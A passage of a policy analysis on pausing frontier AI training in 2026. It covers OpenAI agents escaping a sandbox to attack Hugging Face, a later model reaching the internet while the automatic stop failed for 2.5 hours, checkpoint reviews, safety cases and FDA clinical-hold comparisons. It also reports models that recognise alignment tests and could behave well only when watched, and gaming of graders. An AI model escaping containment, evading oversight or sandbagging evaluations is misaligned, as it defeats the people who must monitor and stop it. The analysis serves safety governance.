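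News reports and commentators often called these events pauses, but that word fits only some of them. OpenAI abandoned one run altogether, and two others had apparently not begun:

| When it began | What stopped | Kind of stop | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | Paused | Until each job met new security rules |
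| Late July | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Paused | Two weeks |
| By 18 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Delayed start | No date given |
| 20 September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | Paused | Until 1 October |
| 20 September | The OpenAI run whose model reached the internet | Abandoned | For good |
| November | Anthropic's next pretraining run | Delayed start | At least six weeks |

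### After the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI discovered on 20 July that hundreds of its AI agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, often with tools such as a web browser. The agents had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing unreleased models.

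OpenAI's first step, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was to stop frontier models from producing output in its research clusters wherever a job could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. The rule depended on what a model could do during the job, not the job's size. It covered a good deal of reinforcement learning and testing but would not have covered ordinary pretraining.

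OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Kahn dates the start of the pause to late July, so it had ended by the time OpenAI announced it on 18 August. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold that day because OpenAI wanted to test its safeguards on smaller runs first. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that OpenAI had not said when the largest run would go ahead.

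On 7 August, OpenAI also determined that Astra, a model it was still training, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In response, it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, having previously required it only for reinforcement learning and evaluations. Astra jobs also had to meet the strictest security rules, and on 18 August a significant number were still waiting to move to safer environments.

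OpenAI's rules were changing at the same time. According to eWeek, the company considered its framework, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for models that could hack by themselves. OpenAI therefore had a partly trained model that had possibly crossed a threshold, and a policy it no longer thought adequate. It could respond quickly because it had written the policy it had to follow, whereas a regulator applying a statute would have found it harder to improvise.

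### Restarting one job at a time

OpenAI lifted the July stop in stages. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then examined each job to decide whether it could safely resume. Some jobs restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority for the new environments.

The conditions depended on the risk of the job. Jobs that ran code written by a model needed a stronger sandbox. For higher-risk jobs, OpenAI separated the network so that breaking into one job or shared service would not by itself give access to the internet. Reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to OpenAI's stronger models also needed monitoring by automated detectors, which inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems.

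This approach is less disruptive than keeping everything stopped until the last problem is solved, but it makes a pause harder to describe. On 18 August, OpenAI's two-week pause had ended, but many Astra jobs were still paused and its largest run was on hold. An official who had ordered "training" to stop would need to know which of these facts mattered under the order.

Some of the cost continues after the restart. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the model output it covers. If the last 20 days of the example run went to reinforcement learning, and nearly all of that computing went into producing the model's attempts, monitoring would cost up to $19 million, as much as leaving the whole cluster idle for four days.

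OpenAI had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, five weeks after deciding that it might be critically dangerous in the wrong environment. On that date Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that heavy use of Astra was straining the company's computing capacity. OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks evidently did not seriously damage the product, although nobody outside OpenAI can say how much earlier or better it would have been without the pause.

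### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model reached the internet from a training environment that was meant to block access. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

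Under OpenAI's August policy, a likely breach of a critical security boundary would page the safety, security and research teams. If they could not establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. If the September alert counted as a likely breach, the run continued for about two hours longer than the policy allowed.

OpenAI's monitoring had still improved since July. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had not monitored every run in which models used tools. In September the monitoring worked, and a person saw the alert almost at once. The failure came between learning of the problem and stopping the run, a step that OpenAI had either not tested or not tested well enough in its summer work.

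OpenAI abandoned the run. "We will not resume training this particular model," it wrote in its incident report (quoted in Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). TechSpot reports that the company planned a new run with better alignment, meaning training that makes a model more likely to behave as its developer intends. Abandoning the run makes sense if the developer suspects that training has rewarded the wrong behaviour, because better network security would keep the model from getting out again but might not stop it from trying.

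The word "fresh" leaves open how much training OpenAI repeated. OpenAI could have restarted from the pretrained base model, repeating only the reinforcement learning, or from an earlier checkpoint saved before the problem appeared. Either would repeat far less training than starting from nothing. In the example run, where reinforcement learning takes up the last 20 of 100 days, returning to the base model would mean repeating at most 20 days.

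### The second pause

OpenAI also stopped work on its other most capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November, dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October. Accounts of what it covered differ slightly. Stan and TechSpot report that OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use. Kahn quotes Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for the risks of self-improving AI, as saying that "all inference" for these models had stopped.

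It is not clear that any pretraining stopped. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* describes OpenAI as resuming reinforcement learning and internal use. A ban on inference would halt both, but pretraining could continue. The autumn pause is good evidence about stopping reinforcement learning, which is the harder stage to resume. For pretraining, the long record of hardware failures is still better evidence than anything OpenAI did in 2026.

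The public also learned the dates late. OpenAI disclosed the pause on 25 September, five days after it began, and KSL reported the resumption on 23 October, about three weeks after the end date OpenAI later gave. Some jobs may have restarted earlier than others, as they had in the summer. Outsiders would have found it hard to tell on a given day in October whether the pause was still in force.

### Who decided that it was safe to resume?

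OpenAI set its own conditions for ending the September pause. Kahn reports that it promised to confirm that it had closed the gap in its network controls and to do more red-teaming. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes a looser version, in which training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That version is harder to check than the one Kahn reports because it depends on how confident the company feels.

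During the summer pause, OpenAI judged its new controls good enough to resume some work. It described them publicly on 18 August and had another escape 33 days later. Kahn concludes that the August improvements were insufficient, and that seems right. In OpenAI's defense, no security work finds every gap, the second incident was much smaller, and the company disclosed it within a week. But an outside reviewer might have asked to see the automatic stop work before allowing the runs to continue.

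Outsiders also had little way to judge how serious the problem was. Transluce, an independent research organisation, said it had found signs that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Kahn had received no reply from OpenAI about this, so could not tell whether the company's incident report was complete.

These stops were legally voluntary, but OpenAI was under heavy pressure. It faced a Senate investigation over the July breach, and two days before the second escape, California's governor had signed an executive order telling officials to advance a "kill switch" for frontier models. OpenAI's behaviour therefore doesn't show that a developer would stop as readily after an incident that nobody outside the company had noticed.

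OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would probably have to "hit pause" again as AI develops and other problems emerge. On 28 September, while its models were still paused, it also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

### A faster way to stop

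OpenAI responded to the failed stop with Control Room, a system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to OpenAI, it connects to every research job in which a model produces output, including models' attempts during training and evaluation. If Control Room breaks down, model output stops. This default is safer because the company loses some computing time in a fault, rather than having a model keep running with no working way to stop it.

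The 35 seconds start only after the decision to stop a run, so a faster switch alone might have made little difference in September. The automatic rules matter more. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a rule that stops a job if monitoring detects that its model has reached the internet. OpenAI had expected an automatic stop in September too, and the new rule will need regular tests to show that it works.

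A government could reasonably ask other developers for a similar system, because they could then carry out a halt order quickly. But Control Room works on model output, so developers would need a separate way to release the chips or end the job if ordered to stop pretraining.

### Anthropic's delayed start

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) called this a pause, but the company had not begun the run. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment first. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

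Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that when Anthropic delayed pretraining, it moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects including alignment. Anthropic kept selling its existing models.

Delaying a run is much easier than stopping one halfway, because there is no half-trained model to protect and the developer can still change the data, the architecture and the security of the cluster. OpenAI had to strengthen its environments while some of its jobs waited to use them, whereas Anthropic could do the work before anything depended on it. But a developer that delays a run has to act without an incident to point to. Waiting six weeks because something might go wrong is hard to justify to investors, and few companies have tried it.

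The postponement also moves the start of the run past 1 January 2027, when New York's RAISE Act takes effect. A run that started in November might well have been in progress on that date. Nothing suggests that the Act influenced the decision, and the delay makes little practical difference because Anthropic's earlier models already bring the company under the law. But under a law that depended on when training started, the same six weeks could determine whether the old or new rules applied.

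### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of its length (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

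The estimate assumes that Anthropic's research and development continues while the run waits, so the later run can use better methods. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, they would be roughly 13% better after six weeks. A run that would have needed 100 days could then reach the same result in about 88, recovering about 12 of the 42 lost days.

The remaining difference is probably because the forecast concerns a later event than this model's release. Dangerous capabilities may come from a successor, and most of the research leading to it can continue without waiting for one pretraining run. If a rival company would have developed those capabilities first anyway, delaying Anthropic's run might not change the date.

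The estimate of 2 to 3 days may be too low. Lifland believes the model slightly underestimates the delay. The figure also covers postponing a pretraining run without stopping research, so it does not appear to count the loss of more than 100 people from capabilities work. It also comes from a group that wants much more drastic action. Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group's position doesn't make the estimate wrong, but the estimate is the output of one model with debatable assumptions, not a measurement.

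Amodei and Lifland are largely measuring different things. Six weeks is a real sacrifice for a company whose competitors are a few months behind, but stopping one run while the surrounding research continues achieves very little for a government that wants more time before AI becomes dangerous. The delay may still be worthwhile for its stated purpose, since it gives Anthropic six more weeks to improve security before there are weights to steal.

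Lifland finds that another of Anthropic's measures could have a larger effect than a late start. The company will try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it did so throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, the forecasting model predicts that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposes as law, the delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months. These forecasts are highly uncertain, and the one for the longer wait generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The waiting period has a larger effect because it delays the use of each model to build the next, while a late start happens only once.

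### Stopping together

Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, but recognised that agreement might be difficult. A shared pause would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of stopping, but it would also raise a legal problem that a company stopping alone does not face.

On 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had called for slower development that month, and Altman's support for the call helped trigger the suit, according to TechSpot. Amodei had also asked the government for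 a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

The subscribers have to show an agreement, and similar public statements alone are not enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court dismissed a case against telephone companies because the plaintiffs had shown only that the companies behaved alike. The 2026 pauses look like separate decisions. OpenAI paused after its own security failures, the first time before Amodei's call, and Anthropic postponed its run two months after OpenAI's second pause.

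An explicit agreement to stop at the same time would be much riskier, even if everyone had good motives. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers who agreed to pause because racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument. A law requiring every developer to stop would avoid this risk, because obeying a statute is not a private agreement between competitors.

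## Can reviews at checkpoints replace a full stop?

Reviews at checkpoints can replace a full stop for most of pretraining. The developer tests a saved copy of the model while training continues, and stops the run only if the results are bad. This works less well during reinforcement learning, when a model with tools can do harm before the results arrive. It also depends on the developer being able to stop quickly, which OpenAI failed to do in September 2026. But reviews let a developer decide before an emergency what would justify a stop.

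### How a review works

Before the run starts, the developer chooses the review points and writes down which results would stop training. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that companies could share much of this plan with the public or trusted partners, including the expected dates, compute and abilities, and how they will monitor risks during the run. Limits set in advance are harder to relax later, which matters because by day 60 the example run has cost $288 million and its developer will badly want to finish it.

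At each review point, the engineers save a checkpoint and copy it to an isolated cluster. The partly trained copy needs more training before the tests. The testers first train it while lowering the learning rate to zero, as Meta did with Llama 3, because a high rate leaves the weights unsettled. They then fine-tune it to follow instructions and use tools.

Evaluators call this work elicitation. It also includes letting the model reason in writing before it answers and taking the best of several attempts. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In a public history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations in the policy's first year left out basic techniques such as these.

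The testers then measure dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. They also run alignment tests to see whether the model deceives people, sabotages work or gets around restrictions. Alignment tests are of limited use during pretraining because later training stages shape most of a model's behaviour.

Finally, the developer compares the results with its limits. Cheap automated tests usually come first. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, these can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level but cannot prove that it has. OpenAI therefore also considers expert red-teaming and more expensive outside evaluations. The developer then continues training, adds safeguards or stops.

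OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra after a preliminary finding on 7 August 2026. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the "Critical" level. If OpenAI had waited for that confirmation, Astra would have gone 25 more days without the stricter rules.

### Should training wait for the results?

Testing is cheap compared with training. If a review of the example run uses 2,000 chips for three days, the computing costs $288,000 at the assumed $2 per chip-hour. If the whole cluster sits idle for those three days, the developer loses another $14.4 million. A 25-day wait, the time OpenAI spent on Astra, would cost $120 million, or a quarter of the run's budget.

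If training continues during a review that goes badly, the developer would have to lock away the newer checkpoints, losing up to $14.4 million of computing. But if only one review in 20 goes badly, the average loss from continuing is about $0.7 million per review, far less than the cost of waiting every time.

This comparison leaves out any harm the model does in the meantime. On these figures, waiting costs about $13.7 million more per review than continuing, so waiting is worthwhile if three more days of training would cause more than that in expected harm. OpenAI's framework counts $1 billion in damage as severe harm. For an accident of that size, waiting is worthwhile if the extra training would raise the accident's probability by more than about 1.4 percentage points.

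The probability should usually be far lower in pretraining, but it could be much higher in reinforcement learning. Most of the damage would also fall on people outside the company, so the developer's own gains and losses are a poor guide to whether it should wait.

A sensible rule would let pretraining continue while the tests run, but forbid using the newer checkpoints for other work until the results are in. The developer would wait for the results before starting reinforcement learning or giving the model more powerful tools, and after any alarming finding.

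### How far apart should the reviews be?

The simplest schedule is a review each time compute rises by a fixed multiple. If the last review falls at the end of the example run, reviews at every fourfold rise take place on days 1.6, 6.3, 25 and 100, so the last gap covers three quarters of the run. With twofold spacing, the last gap still covers half. In general, if reviews take place at every r-fold rise, the last gap covers 1 − 1/r of the run.

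| Schedule | Review days | Last gap | Computing in last gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fourfold rise | 1.6, 6.3, 25, 100 | 75 days | $360 million |
| Every twofold rise | 1.6, 3.1, 6.3, 12.5, 25, 50, 100 | 50 days | $240 million |
| Every 25 days | 25, 50, 75, 100 | 25 days | $120 million |
| Every 10 days | 10, 20, and so on to 100 | 10 days | $48 million |
| By stage | 25, 50, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 | 5 days | $24 million |

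It makes sense to schedule reviews each time compute grows by a set multiple, because models tend to improve by a similar proportion with each doubling. A model may therefore change as much between days 5 and 10 as between days 50 and 100. A review every 10 days may find little new late in the run, since compute rises by only 11% from day 90 to day 100. Frequent reviews also produce more false alarms, as repeated looks at the data do in clinical trials.

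But reviews spaced by multiples come mostly in the first weeks, when the model is probably weaker than models the developer has already tested. The long gap comes at the end, when the model is strongest. If reinforcement learning takes up the last 20 days, all of it falls within that gap.

The last schedule in the table deals with this by adding a review at the end of pretraining, on day 80, and another every five days after that. The six reviews before the end of the run would cost about $1.7 million in test computing. If the developer waited three days for each result from day 80 onwards, it would also lose 12 days of the whole cluster's time, worth $57.6 million. These waits are expensive, but they come when the model is most likely to be dangerous.

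Early company policies relied on a safety buffer to make long gaps between tests acceptable. Anthropic's first policy called for tests that would give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous level. Effective compute is a measure that counts better methods as extra computing. A model that passed on day 25 would then need at least six times as much training to become dangerous, and the example run ends at four times as much.

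Anthropic could not make the sixfold buffer work as planned. According to its policy history, its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, and it could not predict the buffer confidently with its techniques. The company relied on rough predictions instead and judged the risk minimal, partly because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

A model's abilities can jump suddenly during training. Anthropic researchers found in 2022 that small language models became much better at learning from text in their input between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A developer that cannot predict such jumps has little basis for leaving 75 days between reviews.

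### From fixed intervals to company judgement

The early policies of the three leading American developers set testing intervals in effective compute. They generally counted from the last model tested, which can give quite different dates from counting back from the end of a run. Suppose the developer of the example run tested its previous model a year earlier, and that model used a fifth as much compute with methods a third as efficient. The new run would end at 15 times the previous model's effective compute. It would reach four times that model's effective compute 4/15 of the way through, on day 27.

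| Early policy | Review at every | Reviews during the example run | Time left after the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold rise | Day 27 | 73 days |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Twofold rise | Days 13, 27 and 53 | 47 days |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold rise | Day 40 | 60 days |

Google DeepMind's sixfold rule happens to leave less training time unreviewed than Anthropic's fourfold rule, because the date of the last review depends on the size of the previous model. If the previous model had more than a quarter of the new run's effective compute, the fourfold rule would require no review during training.

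Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set three-month intervals between evaluations to catch improvements from fine-tuning and similar work. Anthropic once finished its evaluations three days late because its teams wanted to improve their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. The longer interval is reasonable, but the whole example run would fit between two reviews six months apart.

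Current policies leave more to the company's judgement. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead, and it publishes Risk Reports on its own models.

Anthropic has also weakened its promise to stop. The first version of its policy required a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allowed interim measures while the required safeguards were not ready. The company now says it cannot commit to its full recommendations alone, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. It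 can still choose to pause, and it delayed a run in November 2026, but outsiders can no longer point to a rule that would have required the delay.

OpenAI's May 2026 framework says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development. Its procedures apply to models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, so they largely exclude a half-trained model that nobody uses. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework covers more of training because it requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, relies on early-warning tests with alert levels and no longer gives a fixed multiple of compute.

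*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compared the policies of 12 companies. Nine policies addressed how often to evaluate models, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Those of Cohere and xAI did neither. In one of the more direct policies, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached Meta's critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

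There is good reason to drop fixed multiples, since reinforcement learning and better methods have made compute a worse guide to a model's abilities. But an inspector can check whether a company tested a model on day 25 much more easily than whether it tested "when appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly finds that discretionary wording limits what regulators can verify. Seven of the 12 companies it assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors.

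### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most specific public rules on testing during training. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says these begin before training and continue after release, with a full risk assessment immediately before the model goes on the market.

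The company chooses whether to schedule the lighter tests, which can be automated, by time, compute or stage of development. It must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may continue development only if it finds the risks acceptable. According to another law firm, Kennedys, the company must reassess its whole safety framework at least every 12 months after release, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate.

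The Code therefore requires checkpoint reviews but leaves the hardest choice, how to space them, to the developer. A signatory that could justify fourfold spacing could leave the last 75 days of the example run without a review. A better rule would require a review before reinforcement learning begins and set a maximum gap between reviews after that. California's SB 53 is less demanding. It requires large developers to describe their capability thresholds in a published framework but sets no dates for testing during a run.

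### A safety case before reinforcement learning

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for reinforcement learning is stricter than the Code. Developers would need safety documentation before continuing a frontier run, ideally in the form of a "safety case". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to decisions about development, including training and fine-tuning.

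A checkpoint review asks whether a model has crossed a limit. A safety case also has to explain why the next stage of training would be safe even if the tests missed something. OpenAI's guidelines divide the technical argument into alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. The developer should:

- check the training data and graders, and repair tasks that let the model score well by cheating
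- secure both the sandbox and the research systems around it, and keep attacking them to find weaknesses
- monitor the model well enough to catch known kinds of misbehaviour, with a deadline for answering each priority alert
- keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter

A colleague then writes a "dissent report", identifying flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the executives responsible for a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

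Under the guidelines, an approved run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the developer should already have a plan for pausing every run that relies on it. This is a useful addition to scheduled reviews because an assumption can fail between them.

IT之家 also reports that a developer should be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model, for example to generate data for another model or grade that model's work. If the example run failed its review on day 90, a developer that couldn't trace this might lock up the checkpoint but leave thousands of its answers in the next model's training data.

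These are early guidelines, and OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. The proposal also covers only reinforcement learning, so the first 80 days of the example run would need separate reviews. The people with vetoes all work for the developer, and a veto is much easier for an executive to use when a regulator will eventually read the same document.

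OpenAI has since proposed that, at successive thresholds, all frontier developers show their safeguards are adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but that OpenAI left open the threshold and the standard for passing. One suggested measure of progress is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate it with little computation at any point in pretraining. It would be less useful in reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

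### What tests of an unfinished model can miss

A partly trained model can seem safer than the finished model will be. Suppose the developer of the example run will stop if the model solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The fine-tuned copies solve 10% on day 25 and 22% on day 50. If the score keeps rising by 12 percentage points with each doubling of compute, it will reach about 30% when pretraining ends on day 80. If reinforcement learning then adds 25 points, as it did for the developer's previous model, the finished model will solve 55%. The developer should therefore already be preparing on day 50 for a model above the limit, even though the current score is well below it.

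Developers can improve such forecasts by training a series of smaller models and extending the trend. OpenAI used this method to forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But it reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. The method provides good evidence about overall progress but weaker evidence about a particular dangerous skill, especially one that appears only after reinforcement learning.

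A safety margin is the natural response to this uncertainty. OpenAI treats the result of one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. In the hacking example, the developer might set an alert at 20% and strengthen the cluster's security on day 50. Some of these precautions would prove unnecessary, but extra security for the last 50 days would probably cost much less than stopping the run.

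Experts also need days or weeks to examine a model thoroughly, and the checkpoint they are testing goes out of date as training continues. A 25-day assessment that began on day 50 would finish on day 75, when the latest model would have been trained with 1.5 times as much compute as the one tested. Quick automated tests on each new checkpoint can show whether it has changed enough to need another full assessment.

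The hardest problem is that models can recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering the possibility doesn't necessarily make a model behave better, but if a model behaved well only when it suspected a test, a 96% rate would make the problem very hard to find.

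Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases where it doesn't suspect a test, and never otherwise. If it suspects 96% of tests, it would misbehave in only 0.4% of all tests. It would have a 67% chance of passing 100 independent tests, and testers would need about 750 tests to have a 95% chance of catching it. If the model never suspected a test, it would almost certainly fail at least one of the first 100.

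Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". For capability tests, developers can make it harder for a model to hide its ability by training a copy to do well on the tasks. For alignment, testers can make tests more realistic, and developers can study what the model does in ordinary training jobs. OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.

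Monitoring has limits too. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to find out why it acted as it did. This reasoning became harder to monitor in Astra and similar models, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026. Korbak had investigated the cause.

Outside evaluators working inside the company could reduce several of these problems, and Amodei wants federal law to require them. They could begin work before a review is due, see the training records and question a test chosen because it suits the company. 卜's article links to a September report that OpenAI would let outside organisations assess models during training and development.

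An evaluator needs more than access to be independent. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues argue that safety work depends on close collaboration with outside experts, and that their dismissals have left employees unsure what they may discuss with those experts. The letter gives only one side of the dispute, but it shows why an evaluator's rights should not depend on a company's informal practices. A law or contract could guarantee access to each checkpoint, protect employees who answer evaluators' questions, and let evaluators report a failed review directly to a regulator.

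## How are clinical trials halted or moved to new rules?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can halt a clinical trial with a phone call, and it uses this power hundreds of times a year. The company running the trial gets written reasons within 30 days and can then follow a clear process to restart it. When the rules change, regulators have usually given existing trials years to adapt or let them finish under the old rules. By contrast, when the US government paused some research on dangerous viruses in 2014, the pause was meant to last less than a year but lasted more than three.

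### The clinical hold

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first apply to the FDA, which has 30 days to review the plan. The FDA can block the trial at that point or suspend it later. In both cases its order is a clinical hold, and the rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010). For a Phase 1 trial, usually a small first test in people, the main grounds are:

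- an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to the volunteers
- unqualified researchers
- misleading, wrong or seriously incomplete information for those researchers
- too little information for the FDA to assess the risks

In Phase 2 and 3 trials, which are later and larger, the FDA can also impose a hold if the trial's design is clearly inadequate to meet its objectives.

The FDA can therefore stop a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous, if the company, known as the sponsor, has not supplied the information needed to judge the danger. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would require an incident first. The FDA can also put a trial on hold because of its design. The agency's *IND Application Procedures* gives the example of a plan to dose every volunteer at once with a drug that might cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction.

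A hold can be complete or partial, according to FDA guidance from 2000. A partial hold might stop one study of a drug but not another, or forbid only the higher doses. While a study is on hold, the sponsor may not recruit patients. Patients already taking the drug should stop, unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety.

The FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor before issuing a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. The director of the division reviewing the drug decides whether to issue the hold, under procedures that the FDA (2018) set for its drug centre. To restart the trial, the sponsor sends a "complete response" addressing every problem in the hold letter. The FDA then has 30 days to lift the hold or explain why it will not, but the trial stays stopped even if the FDA misses that deadline. The sponsor can ask for reconsideration. If the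 trial has been on hold for a year, the FDA may class the whole application as inactive.

If a regulator used the same procedure to stop the example run on day 45, it might take 30 days to send its reasons, the developer two weeks to answer, and the regulator another 30 days to decide. By then the run would have been idle for 74 days.

### How common holds are and how long they last

The FDA halted trials an average of 664 times a year from 2017 to 2021, up from 557 a year in an earlier period, according to a Wall Street Journal count summarised in the Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023). Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* reports 380 clinical holds by the FDA's drug centre in fiscal year 2022, the most in 12 years. Holds on gene and cell therapies, however, fell to 70 in 2022,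 less than half the number in 2018.

Most new drugs avoid an early hold. In fiscal year 2013, the drug centre put 125 of 1,410 new applications (about 9%) on hold during the first 30 days. More than half of the held applications became active within a year. Safety is rarely the reason a trial ends altogether. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* classified 28,561 stopped trials and found that about 3% had ended over safety or side effects, and 37% because they recruited too few patients.

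*Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* (Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues, 2022) found 39 publicly disclosed holds on cancer drugs between 2016 and 2021. Holds over toxicity took a median of 74 days to resolve, which happens to match the timetable above. Holds over manufacturing took 108 days. The sample is small and leaves out undisclosed holds. Holds on gene and cell therapies seem to take longer to resolve. Of the 33 announced from 2020 to 2022, about 80% were lifted, after an average of 6.2 months.

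At $4.8 million a day, 74 idle days would cost an AI developer $355 million, and 108 would cost $518 million, more than the whole example run. If other work on the chips recovered 60% of that cost, the developer would still lose $142 million or $207 million. Smaller companies would probably suffer most. Snyder and colleagues found that toxicity holds cut the market value of small and medium-sized biotech companies by a median of 15%, while the median for large ones was zero.

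A hold can also spread from one product to another. In January 2026, the FDA placed two Regenxbio gene therapies on hold after a participant who had received one of them developed a tumour, as BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'* (2026) reports. OpenAI has similarly proposed pausing every run that relies on the same flawed safety case.

### The AstraZeneca vaccine trial

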